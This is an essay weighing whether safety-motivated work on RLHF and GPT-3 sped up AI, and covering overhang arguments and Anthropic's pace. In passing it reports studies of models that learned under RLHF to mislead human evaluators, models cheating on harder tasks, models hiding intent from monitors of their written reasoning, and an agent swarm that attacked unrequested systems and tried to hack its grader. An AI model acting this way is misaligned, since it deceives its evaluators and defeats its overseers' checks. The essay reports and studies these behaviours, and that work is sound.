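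RLHF's advantage over imitating good example answers is much smaller. Christiano argued that imitation would have worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. If so, it would also have steered models nearly as well, because customers liked InstructGPT largely for doing what they asked. He can't easily claim that RLHF had a small commercial effect but greatly improved steering. He seems to accept this, since he suspects that RLHF and imitation differ little in how dangerous they make a model of a given usefulness, and says that only experiments can settle it. He does value RLHF's flexibility, because a developer can change where the reward comes from, as the experiments with debate require.

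### Fixed, or out of sight?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks RLHF made things worse. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs but also stop the software from reporting others, so the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. Wentworth argues that RLHF similarly rewards a model for mistakes that people systematically overlook. His example is the robot hand that only seemed to be grasping an object.

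Casper and colleagues separate problems that better methods could solve within RLHF, such as careless labellers and poor camera angles, from fundamental ones that would require an approach other than RLHF. The fundamental problems most relevant to this argument are that people can't judge difficult work well and that a model can mislead them, since it learns from their approval and not from whether the work is good. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half the critical errors in a model's summaries.

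In 2023, nobody had yet shown that ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to encourage deception, would teach a model to mislead real evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the passages, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the evaluators were fooled.

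| | Questions, reward model trained on the same task | Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

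The models became hardly any more accurate. They learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programming experiment was not strictly RLHF, because the reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The team chose this reward after a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

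Wentworth was right that RLHF can make errors harder to see, but the same experiment also supports Christiano's reply that researchers can still study hidden problems by training a model with weak evaluators and having stronger ones check the results. Wen and colleagues did this, and evaluators with three minutes missed errors that someone with the answer key could see. The reply is weaker for tasks where nobody has an answer key, which are the tasks that worry Wentworth.

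A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it treats trial and error as either working or failing. If success is a matter of degree, the commenter argued, RLHF might fix enough problems to change the outcome. Wentworth answered that companies fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so safety researchers add nothing by working on RLHF even where it helps. This is the replaceability argument again, and it implies that the early work did less good as well as less harm.

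A model that behaves well in tests may also give its developer false confidence. In Thaman's study, some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. Reassuring tests can affect decisions, including OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Christiano doubts that companies would have looked for deeper solutions without RLHF. He expects they would have used cruder patches, which could hide problems just as well. That seems likely for a company in a hurry to sell a product, although obvious faults might have delayed the release.

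### When a safety score measures capability

Developers often report scores on safety benchmarks as evidence of progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that progress comes from models becoming more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on the safety benchmark.

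| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
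| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as safety research, which they call safetywashing. They were especially critical of alignment with human preferences and of scalable oversight, the two areas where the defence of RLHF is strongest. Some pretrained models without chat training outscored many chat models on MT-Bench, so a developer can apparently raise a model's "alignment" score a lot just by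 scaling up.

The result is a good reason to ignore many safety scores in company announcements. It is a weaker reason to dismiss research on oversight, which doesn't measure a model's own score on a set of questions. Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading evaluators used reading questions from QuALITY to measure how often people approved wrong answers. They did so more often after the model was trained, while its accuracy hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues likewise compared two ways of training the same model. Ren's team accepts that holding the model constant can isolate a safety property, but warns that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

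The negative correlations partly support the defenders. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so people who studied only small models would have underestimated it.

### Should safety researchers avoid useful results?

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. A researcher who argued with Christiano about this wanted a stricter rule, that safety projects should measurably avoid improving general capabilities. People who instead weigh each project's benefits against its harms face commercial pressure and are tempted to justify whatever they already want to do. The researcher blamed InstructGPT for hastening ChatGPT's arrival. He or she thought safety researchers had plenty of other work to do, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models or making them resist adversarial inputs.

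Christiano replied that such a rule would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Unreliable behaviour and confident false statements discourage companies from using AI, so research that fixes them makes AI more valuable. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress with none. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and never worried about side effects, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%.

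The two researchers were partly arguing about different things. The other researcher's rule covers work on general abilities such as reasoning and planning, and allows work that only makes a product easier to sell. It would mostly allow RLHF, which left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged. But the harm this researcher blamed on InstructGPT came through investment and competition, which the rule doesn't cover. Extending the rule to anything that attracts investment would rule out InstructGPT, but also nearly all safety research that works on real products. It is hard to find a version that excludes RLHF but allows practical safety research.

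Christiano's defence of useful safety research applies much better to RLHF than to GPT-3. He has more sympathy for the view that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner in order to study them, because the effect on capabilities is bigger and the research can wait. He also says that people who cared about safety pursued GPT-3 deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities, and that it was not an accidental by-product of safety work.

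### Did the gains need to come so early?

Christiano concedes that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He finds this the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have studied methods better suited to small models while they waited for larger ones. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into easier parts, to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Curie probably had around 6.7 billion parameters, so a model a hundred times larger would be nearly four times the size of the full GPT-3.

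Later research supports his view. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which debates between skilled people helped the judge but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Their own success came eight years after the original proposal. Building GPT-3 in 2020 instead of a year or two later therefore did little for debate directly. It may have brought the models that debate needed sooner, but it would have brought more dangerous models sooner too.

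Other gains, including the summarising results, did not need a model as large as GPT-3. Wen and colleagues used models one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, though small models were much better by 2024, largely because companies had spent heavily on training them.

The main benefit of the early start was the practical experience it gave the alignment team. A company starting in 2021 would have had to gain that experience on a model it was already selling. Christiano thinks such experience also corrects theorists, who sometimes dismiss a method as too complicated without having tried to build anything like it.

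## Does an earlier start make later progress safer?

Some people at OpenAI had another reason to move quickly, which applied even if safety researchers learned nothing from it. Computer chips improve every year, whether or not AI developers use many of them. If developers hold back, the unused computing power becomes a hardware overhang, and AI can advance suddenly as soon as somebody decides to use it. An early start would use up this overhang while models were still too weak to do much harm.

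### Two routes to the same model

Imagine two worlds in which the largest training run initially costs $10 million and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. In one, developers triple their spending every year. In the other, they keep it flat for three years and then raise it 27-fold.

| Year | Steady world: spending | Steady world: compute | Waiting world: spending | Waiting world: compute |
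|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1 | $30 million | 4.2 | $10 million | 1.4 |
| 2 | $90 million | 18 | $10 million | 2.0 |
| 3 | $270 million | 74 | $10 million, then $270 million | 2.7, then 74 |

After three years, developers in both worlds can train the same model, so waiting has not delayed it. But developers in the steady world have had two intermediate models to learn from, while those in the waiting world have had only slightly better versions of the original. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for compute, the loss falls about 7% a year in the steady world. In the waiting world, it falls 5% over three years and then 15% in one step.

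The example assumes that chips improve at the same rate in both worlds, although chip purchases are far higher in one. It also assumes that restraint ends suddenly and completely. If spending in the waiting world rose only ninefold in year 3, that world would still be about nine months behind, so waiting would have gained some time. Finally, the argument holds only if a sudden jump is more dangerous than reaching each level of capability sooner.

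This argument is awkward to use in defence of GPT-3, which took about ten times as much compute as Google's largest T5 model, released seven months earlier. In the steady world, an increase that large would take about 19 months. The colleagues who wanted OpenAI to scale in smaller steps were closer to the gradual path that the argument supports. A defender can reply that the backlog already existed in 2020, and that it was better to use it up with GPT-3 than with something more dangerous.

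### What Christiano actually said

Critics sometimes cite Christiano in support of the overhang argument. In a 2022 online discussion of misconceptions about OpenAI, he recalled the argument as a fairly common motivation there in the early days. In hindsight, he thought the effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. Ellen's 2025 critique quotes him up to this point as a good summary of the case for using up the overhang.

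But Christiano rejected that case, along with another argument he had often heard at OpenAI, that safety researchers had achieved so little in ten years that losing a month hardly mattered. He thought both arguments had been more plausible before GPT-3 but were still wrong, and that people had probably believed them largely because of motivated reasoning. He saw OpenAI's effect on timelines as a significant downside that the organization had not adequately considered. He thought that if OpenAI were focused on the long-term future, it should stop disclosing and deploying improved systems, and probably stop developing them.

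When asked how these statements fit together, Christiano explained that he had compared one benefit with one downside. The benefit was that developers would build powerful AI when it was more expensive, which would slow later progress. The downside was less time for the kind of safety work people were doing five years earlier. He thought the benefit outweighed that downside, but that other downsides were larger still, such as less time for the safety community to grow. He also thought critics exaggerated the harm, and guessed that a year of acceleration reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%.

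His defence of RLHF a few months later put more weight on the benefit. He argued that avoiding RLHF would create a different kind of overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly. The response to ChatGPT, when the public noticed more than two years of progress at once, suggests that this can happen. He also much preferred that training a transformative model cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He did not explain why, but a developer who has just succeeded with $1 billion can probably find ten times as much quite quickly, while going from $10 billion to $100 billion is much harder. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, so even on his estimate, slowing down would have done slightly more good than harm.

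### Altman's version

In 2023 Altman used the argument to explain OpenAI's plans. His *Planning for AGI and Beyond* distinguishes timelines, the time until the first AGI, from takeoff, the time from then until much more powerful successors. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang.

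Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to make the strongest case for this position, though neither worked at OpenAI or fully agreed with it. They accept that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely after a long wait, because hardware may accumulate and more companies may join in. In 2023 the handful of leading laboratories were all Western and most took AI risk seriously, so an agreement between them seemed more feasible than it might be later.

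A commenter on their essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter still favoured acceleration, and explained why with two equally likely hypothetical worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, so acceleration reduces the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and acceleration raises it from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. This advantage depends on the assumed 45-point gain in the second world, and there is no evidence for a gain of that size.

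### Do chips pile up while nobody uses them?

Ellen argues that using more hardware leads suppliers to make more of it. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production. If she is right, the overhang isn't a fixed stock that developers can use up, and the steady world in the example would have more and better chips by year 3 than the waiting world.

Nvidia's sales support this. Its data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion to about $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024, which covered most of 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but Nvidia probably also sold many more chips, and demand for AI was the obvious reason to make them.

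The same figures also limit the objection, because a world that had waited could have expanded production quickly. If spending on chips roughly tripled every year, as it did then, a 27-fold increase would take about three years, so the industry as a whole would see a steep climb rather than the sudden jump in the example.

A single company can move faster by buying chips that would have gone to someone else. This was much easier in 2019, when training runs were small and OpenAI could increase its compute many times over without waiting for new factories. The overhang argument was therefore stronger when the safety team was planning GPT-3 than it is now, which fits Christiano's remark that it was once more plausible.

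Heavy spending could even create an overhang. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors lost patience, companies might cut back on training while their data centres remained. A later recovery could then begin with plenty of idle hardware.

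*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, accuses Altman of using the argument as an excuse, since he soon rushed to build far more computing hardware. The buildout doesn't quite contradict the argument, because chips that a company uses as soon as they arrive don't add to a backlog. But they increase the hardware available when takeoff begins, and Hadshar and Lintz list sudden growth in chip supply among the things that could make takeoff less gradual.

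The website also argues that using all the hardware would not prevent a jump. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands of copies could run on the same machines. Hardware also becomes free when training ends. Writing a token takes about a third as much calculation as training on one, so the machines that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could then have written roughly 900 billion in the time the training took. This was harmless with GPT-3, but running a model as capable as a good AI researcher on that scale would amount to adding a large new workforce.

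### More competitors, and a reason that never expires

Altman expected short timelines to make coordination easier, but the products that shortened timelines also attracted competitors, as the response to ChatGPT showed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the result as a few companies racing for market share and investors' money under little regulation.

Companies with more to lose also have more reason to resist regulation. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay pointed out that OpenAI had successfully lobbied against stricter European rules. Another replied that this dispute was about whether systems such as GPT-3 counted as high-risk, and that governments would probably win a more important dispute.

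A company can use the overhang argument to justify every new model, because there is nearly always some unused hardware. As Ellen notes, a reckless company could use it just as well as a careful one. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared Altman's statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

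OpenAI attached a condition in its statement, writing that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important". The argument for going faster early therefore depends on whether companies slow down later, and whether the time they gain then is worth more than the time they used up earlier.

### What is a month worth?

Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only those will show the more interesting kinds of reward hacking and deception. If he is right, it can make sense to give up time early to have more later.

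Another comment on Hadshar and Lintz's essay suggests a way to compare the two. During a six-month pause, chips would keep improving but AI algorithms would not. If each contributes about half of progress, three months' worth of improvement would build up during the pause, and developers would use it quickly afterwards. The pause would gain six months now and lose three later, so it would be worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two present ones. Someone else in the discussion guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, in which case the pause would gain 6 units of value and lose 30.

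The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3. In the best case for the early start, safety-motivated researchers brought powerful AI forward by only half as much as GPT-3, which lengthened the period between the two by three months to a year. However, the extra months would be worth ten times as much only if they came near the end of that period. Other companies started catching up with GPT-3 within about a year, so many of the extra months probably came soon after its release, when models were still weak.

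In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have made little sense. He thinks the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

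He wants to slow down now partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, as it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. In January he had already written that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

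Some of the research supports him. The best results for debate, for example, came from models newer than those of 2023. OpenAI's main method for checking its models also needed newer systems. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intentions. This became possible only with reasoning models, on which OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023.

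But the comparison with bacteria goes too far. Sydney's hostility in early 2023 and the small models that learned to mislead human evaluators in 2024 let researchers study misbehaviour that people worried about in stronger systems.

If Amodei is right about 2023, his argument also weakens the case for building GPT-3 early. He had wanted to scale language models partly so that safety researchers could work with them, but GPT-3 was much less capable than the models he compares to bacteria. The same argument makes the acceleration look less harmful, because researchers would have lost little valuable time.

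A safety method can also become less useful over time. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on models' written reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating what they do write. The three years since mid-2023 may therefore have been the best ones for this method, and companies were moving as fast as they could during that time.

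### Laws and theories take years

If every model arrives a year sooner, researchers still get the same number of months with each generation, so they lose none of the late time that Christiano and Amodei value. But they lose a year of calendar time, which matters for anything that does not speed up along with AI. Legislatures have a year less to pass laws, and the public has a year less to decide what it wants. If the number of safety researchers grows by 25% a year, losing a year early on leaves 20% fewer of them when the dangerous systems arrive and they are most needed. Christiano thought this loss of calendar time outweighed the benefit of a smaller overhang.

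One reply is that regulation and safety work speed up when AI improves. Hadshar and Lintz note that governments often regulate in response to something they can already see. Christiano has written that people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce AI risk that having a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused a week sooner was no major loss. But he also thought the safety community had been growing independently of interest in AI, so AI progress was not its only source of new members.

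In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions this slow need an early start. In September he also cited more time for public deliberation as a reason to slow down, and a pause in 2023 would have provided that time too, however primitive the models were. It is less certain that governments would have used it. More than three years after the open letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered an early outline of possible legislation.

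Theory may also take years that extra staff cannot shorten. Soares thinks alignment requires serial effort, in which one step has to wait for another, according to the website for his book with Yudkowsky. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If that is right, an early year helps theorists a good deal even if experimenters can do little with it.

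### Saving time for later

Giving up time early to gain time later works only if companies actually slow down later, when much more money is at stake. According to the overhang argument, however, restraint will collapse. Visible danger may make companies more willing to slow down. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

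The commitments so far are small. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

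Stricter measures could recover more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how much of a company's compute can go into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. By the highest estimates, the early work on GPT-3 may have brought AI progress forward by about the same amount.

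Such a cap would create a new overhang. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. If the rule lapsed, the company could move those chips back and more than triple its capabilities research almost at once. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to agree on a more durable arrangement, because they think a year is probably too short to make AI safe.

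## How the researchers judge their own work

In a defence published in January 2023, Christiano stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. But he wrote that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research and may not be good for the world, so each project needs its own argument that it helps with an important failure. He listed some projects that would qualify, such as getting correct answers from a model when people can't easily judge them, or preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data. Much commercial RLHF would not qualify, including the training on users' ratings that taught GPT-4o to flatter people.

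Readers drew very different conclusions from the post, so Christiano added a footnote long afterwards. In it he guessed that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called even this a big acceleration in one sense, and thought it wrong to dismiss it. But he still thought RLHF was great, and that people overestimated how much it changed AI systems compared with the methods developers would otherwise have used.

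In October 2023 Christiano discussed the question with Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Patel suggested that ChatGPT had brought billions of dollars into AI and asked why the work had been worth it. Christiano guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, though he was unsure, and he was glad that governments had started discussing AI. He was more positive about alignment research in general, which he thought would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI development by as much as a year. When Patel asked whether ChatGPT or RLHF had been harmful on balance, Christiano answered only about ChatGPT and gave no separate verdict on RLHF.

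Christiano conceded more in the interview than he had in January. Alignment research helps make AI usable by getting it to do what people want, so it adds to every danger that comes from AI working well. For example, an authoritarian government with obedient AI would need the cooperation of fewer people. Christiano accepted that someone who worried enough about such dangers could reasonably consider alignment research harmful, but he doesn't, because he worries more about AI takeover. People could therefore judge RLHF differently even if they agreed about its effects.

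He also said his contribution was mostly to speed up the development of RLHF, since he had expected somebody to develop it at some point. He was being modest, because Patel had asked how he picked a theoretical problem that turned out to matter so much. Critics also say he sped up RLHF, but they mean it as an accusation.

### What Anthropic's founders said in 2023

Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Olah were all founders of Anthropic. The company's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* credits its founding team with developing scaling laws and leading the effort to train GPT-3, though each of them may not have put it the same way.

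Anthropic acknowledged disagreement about whether RLHF was really safety research and answered that it was. It wrote that its later work on Constitutional AI and debate would have been impossible without RLHF. It did not say whether GPT-3 was safety research, and mentioned it in the statement mainly to help explain why the founders expected rapid progress. Anthropic also wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology. It presented this as a future danger, although critics would say that its founders had already hastened such deployment.

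Schulman and Leike have both explained why they thought ChatGPT worked so well, but in doing so they didn't judge whether they should have helped build it. Schulman's later move to Anthropic suggests at most that his priorities changed.

### What Anthropic does not publish

Anthropic's publication policy is the clearest sign that its founders changed their minds about part of their earlier work. In 2020 many of them co-authored a paper that showed competitors how OpenAI had made GPT-3. By 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress across the field. The founders did not present this as a correction of what they had done at OpenAI, but it is hard to see how the new policy would have allowed the GPT-3 paper.

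Anthropic's policy in *Core Views* would probably have allowed researchers to publish RLHF. The statement divides research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities means new methods for making models behave well, and alignment science means looking for the weaknesses in those methods. Anthropic put RLHF under alignment capabilities, which it does publish. But such methods can also speed up AI development. *Core Views* also warns that AI could speed up its own development. One of its examples is Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, which had reduced the company's need for human feedback.

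The policy also doesn't cover products. One reader of *Core Views* asked why Anthropic was releasing Claude to the public, since this seemed only to intensify the race. The reader thought that if the reason was to pay for safety research, the company should say so.

Some people believed Anthropic had promised more than it had. A commenter on Ellen's 2025 critique recalled telling several employees that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had sincerely thought the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Some replied that this had been a priority in practice for a while, but never a commitment. This is one person's memory of a conversation at a party, so it doesn't establish what the founders told investors. The restraint did not last, and by September 2026 Karpf described Anthropic as winning the AI race.

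### "Also accelerates the field"

In 2026, Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development, though more about the present than the past. Anthropic had written in *Core Views* that it might prefer AI to arrive over centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had come to see the pace of AI as something that companies and governments could choose. But he also argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, which suggests that he does not regret the earlier speed.

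Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he recalls being haunted around 2016 by the question of whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI, and that a careful company could make others more careful too, which he calls a race to the top. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

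Amodei thinks the method works best for the company in the lead, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He grants that Anthropic has made many mistakes but concludes that its record over six years validates the strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The admission matters because critics blame Amodei more than anyone else, and he concedes part of their account of how the harm happens. But the six years he refers to begin at about the time he left OpenAI, so they leave out the scaling laws and GPT-3. The essay opens with an account of his career that goes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to the founding of Anthropic and omits GPT-3, whose development he led in between.

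It is also unclear how a track record could validate this strategy, which aimed to make AI less risky than it would have been without Anthropic. Anthropic's choices can show that it sometimes gave something up to act on its principles. If rivals copied a practice soon after Anthropic adopted it, that would be some evidence of influence. Neither shows whether the benefit outweighed the harm from a faster race.

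Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied two days later that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and pulls its rivals along in both. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei notes that a company can lead by example to some extent without being ahead, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to accept the downsides of being first. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's record mixed, because the company has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes failed to, and sometimes had less choice than it appeared to.

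### Twice as fast

Between Amodei's two essays, METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measured how fast Anthropic was moving. It spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also examined internal data on models Anthropic had not released. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. By one of METR's comparisons, quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

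The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

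Most of the period METR studied came before Amodei's September essay, which gave faster progress as a reason for slowing down, so the finding doesn't show that he called for a slowdown and then sped up. But it does give a sense of scale for what Anthropic has done since. In November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

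Even if the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks of the year, the remaining 46 weeks, at twice the old pace, would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to. At METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up, they would bring about 51 weeks' worth, and the delay would cancel out the acceleration. Losing six weeks of its lead over competitors is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it probably offsets only a small part of the company's speed-up.

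Anthropic did not comment on the findings until 4 December, after the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to ask about them. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

The committee had also asked why so much was missing from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which was also its reason for not publishing capabilities research. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Withholding the evidence to avoid speeding up rivals also prevents the public from checking how fast Anthropic itself is accelerating.

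### An employee and a sympathetic commenter

In a 2025 critique, Ellen concluded that Anthropic's founders had in effect been moderate accelerationists. The Anthropic employee who questioned Hao's reliability also rejected this critique as a whole, saying that it was one-sided and that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee had joined Anthropic in 2021 because it seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and still thought so. The reply gave no details because the employee had no time for a longer answer and was relying partly on information that is not public, so other readers have little to assess.

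The employee had tried to guard against self-deception, though, by writing down what would be a reason to quit, in some cases before joining and in others when a new issue came up. The employee had also resolved not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay. One reason to quit was a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need. Another commenter asked why the third version of that policy, which had changed the rules, did not already count as a violation in spirit. A written condition is a good defence against slowly lowering one's standards, but it is much weaker if it refers to rules that the company can rewrite.

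Another participant in the discussion defended safety-motivated people at the leading companies, but agreed with Ellen that the release of GPT-3 had clearly shortened timelines and had no direct safety benefit. This commenter also thought it fair to say that Anthropic's leaders had significantly accelerated AI. The commenter saw the benefits as indirect, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave that work to people who worry less, and any slowdown is secondary.

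Anthropic's founders defend RLHF as safety research. The commenter defends GPT-3 on the grounds that people who worry about AI safety act differently once they are in charge, which could be true even if GPT-3 wasn't safety research. Ellen asked what difference their worry had made with GPT-3. OpenAI put it on sale quickly, which suggests the worry made little difference.

### Who has what at stake

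The researchers are the best witnesses to what they did, since only they could report which early experiments failed and what they said to each other in private. But the argument over their work is mostly about what other people would have done without it. Someone who worked at OpenAI in 2019 saw the plans for GPT-3 but had no special knowledge of what Google would have built if GPT-3 hadn't existed.

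Their interests matter more on this question. Amodei and his co-founders own large stakes in Anthropic. Two months before the shares began trading, Karpf noted that the company was talking to investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei says the company's reputation for safety also helps it hire, so a founder who publicly called the strategy a mistake would damage the company. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else would justify what Anthropic is doing. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His confidence may be sincere and even correct, but outsiders can infer little from it because he would have good reason to express it either way.

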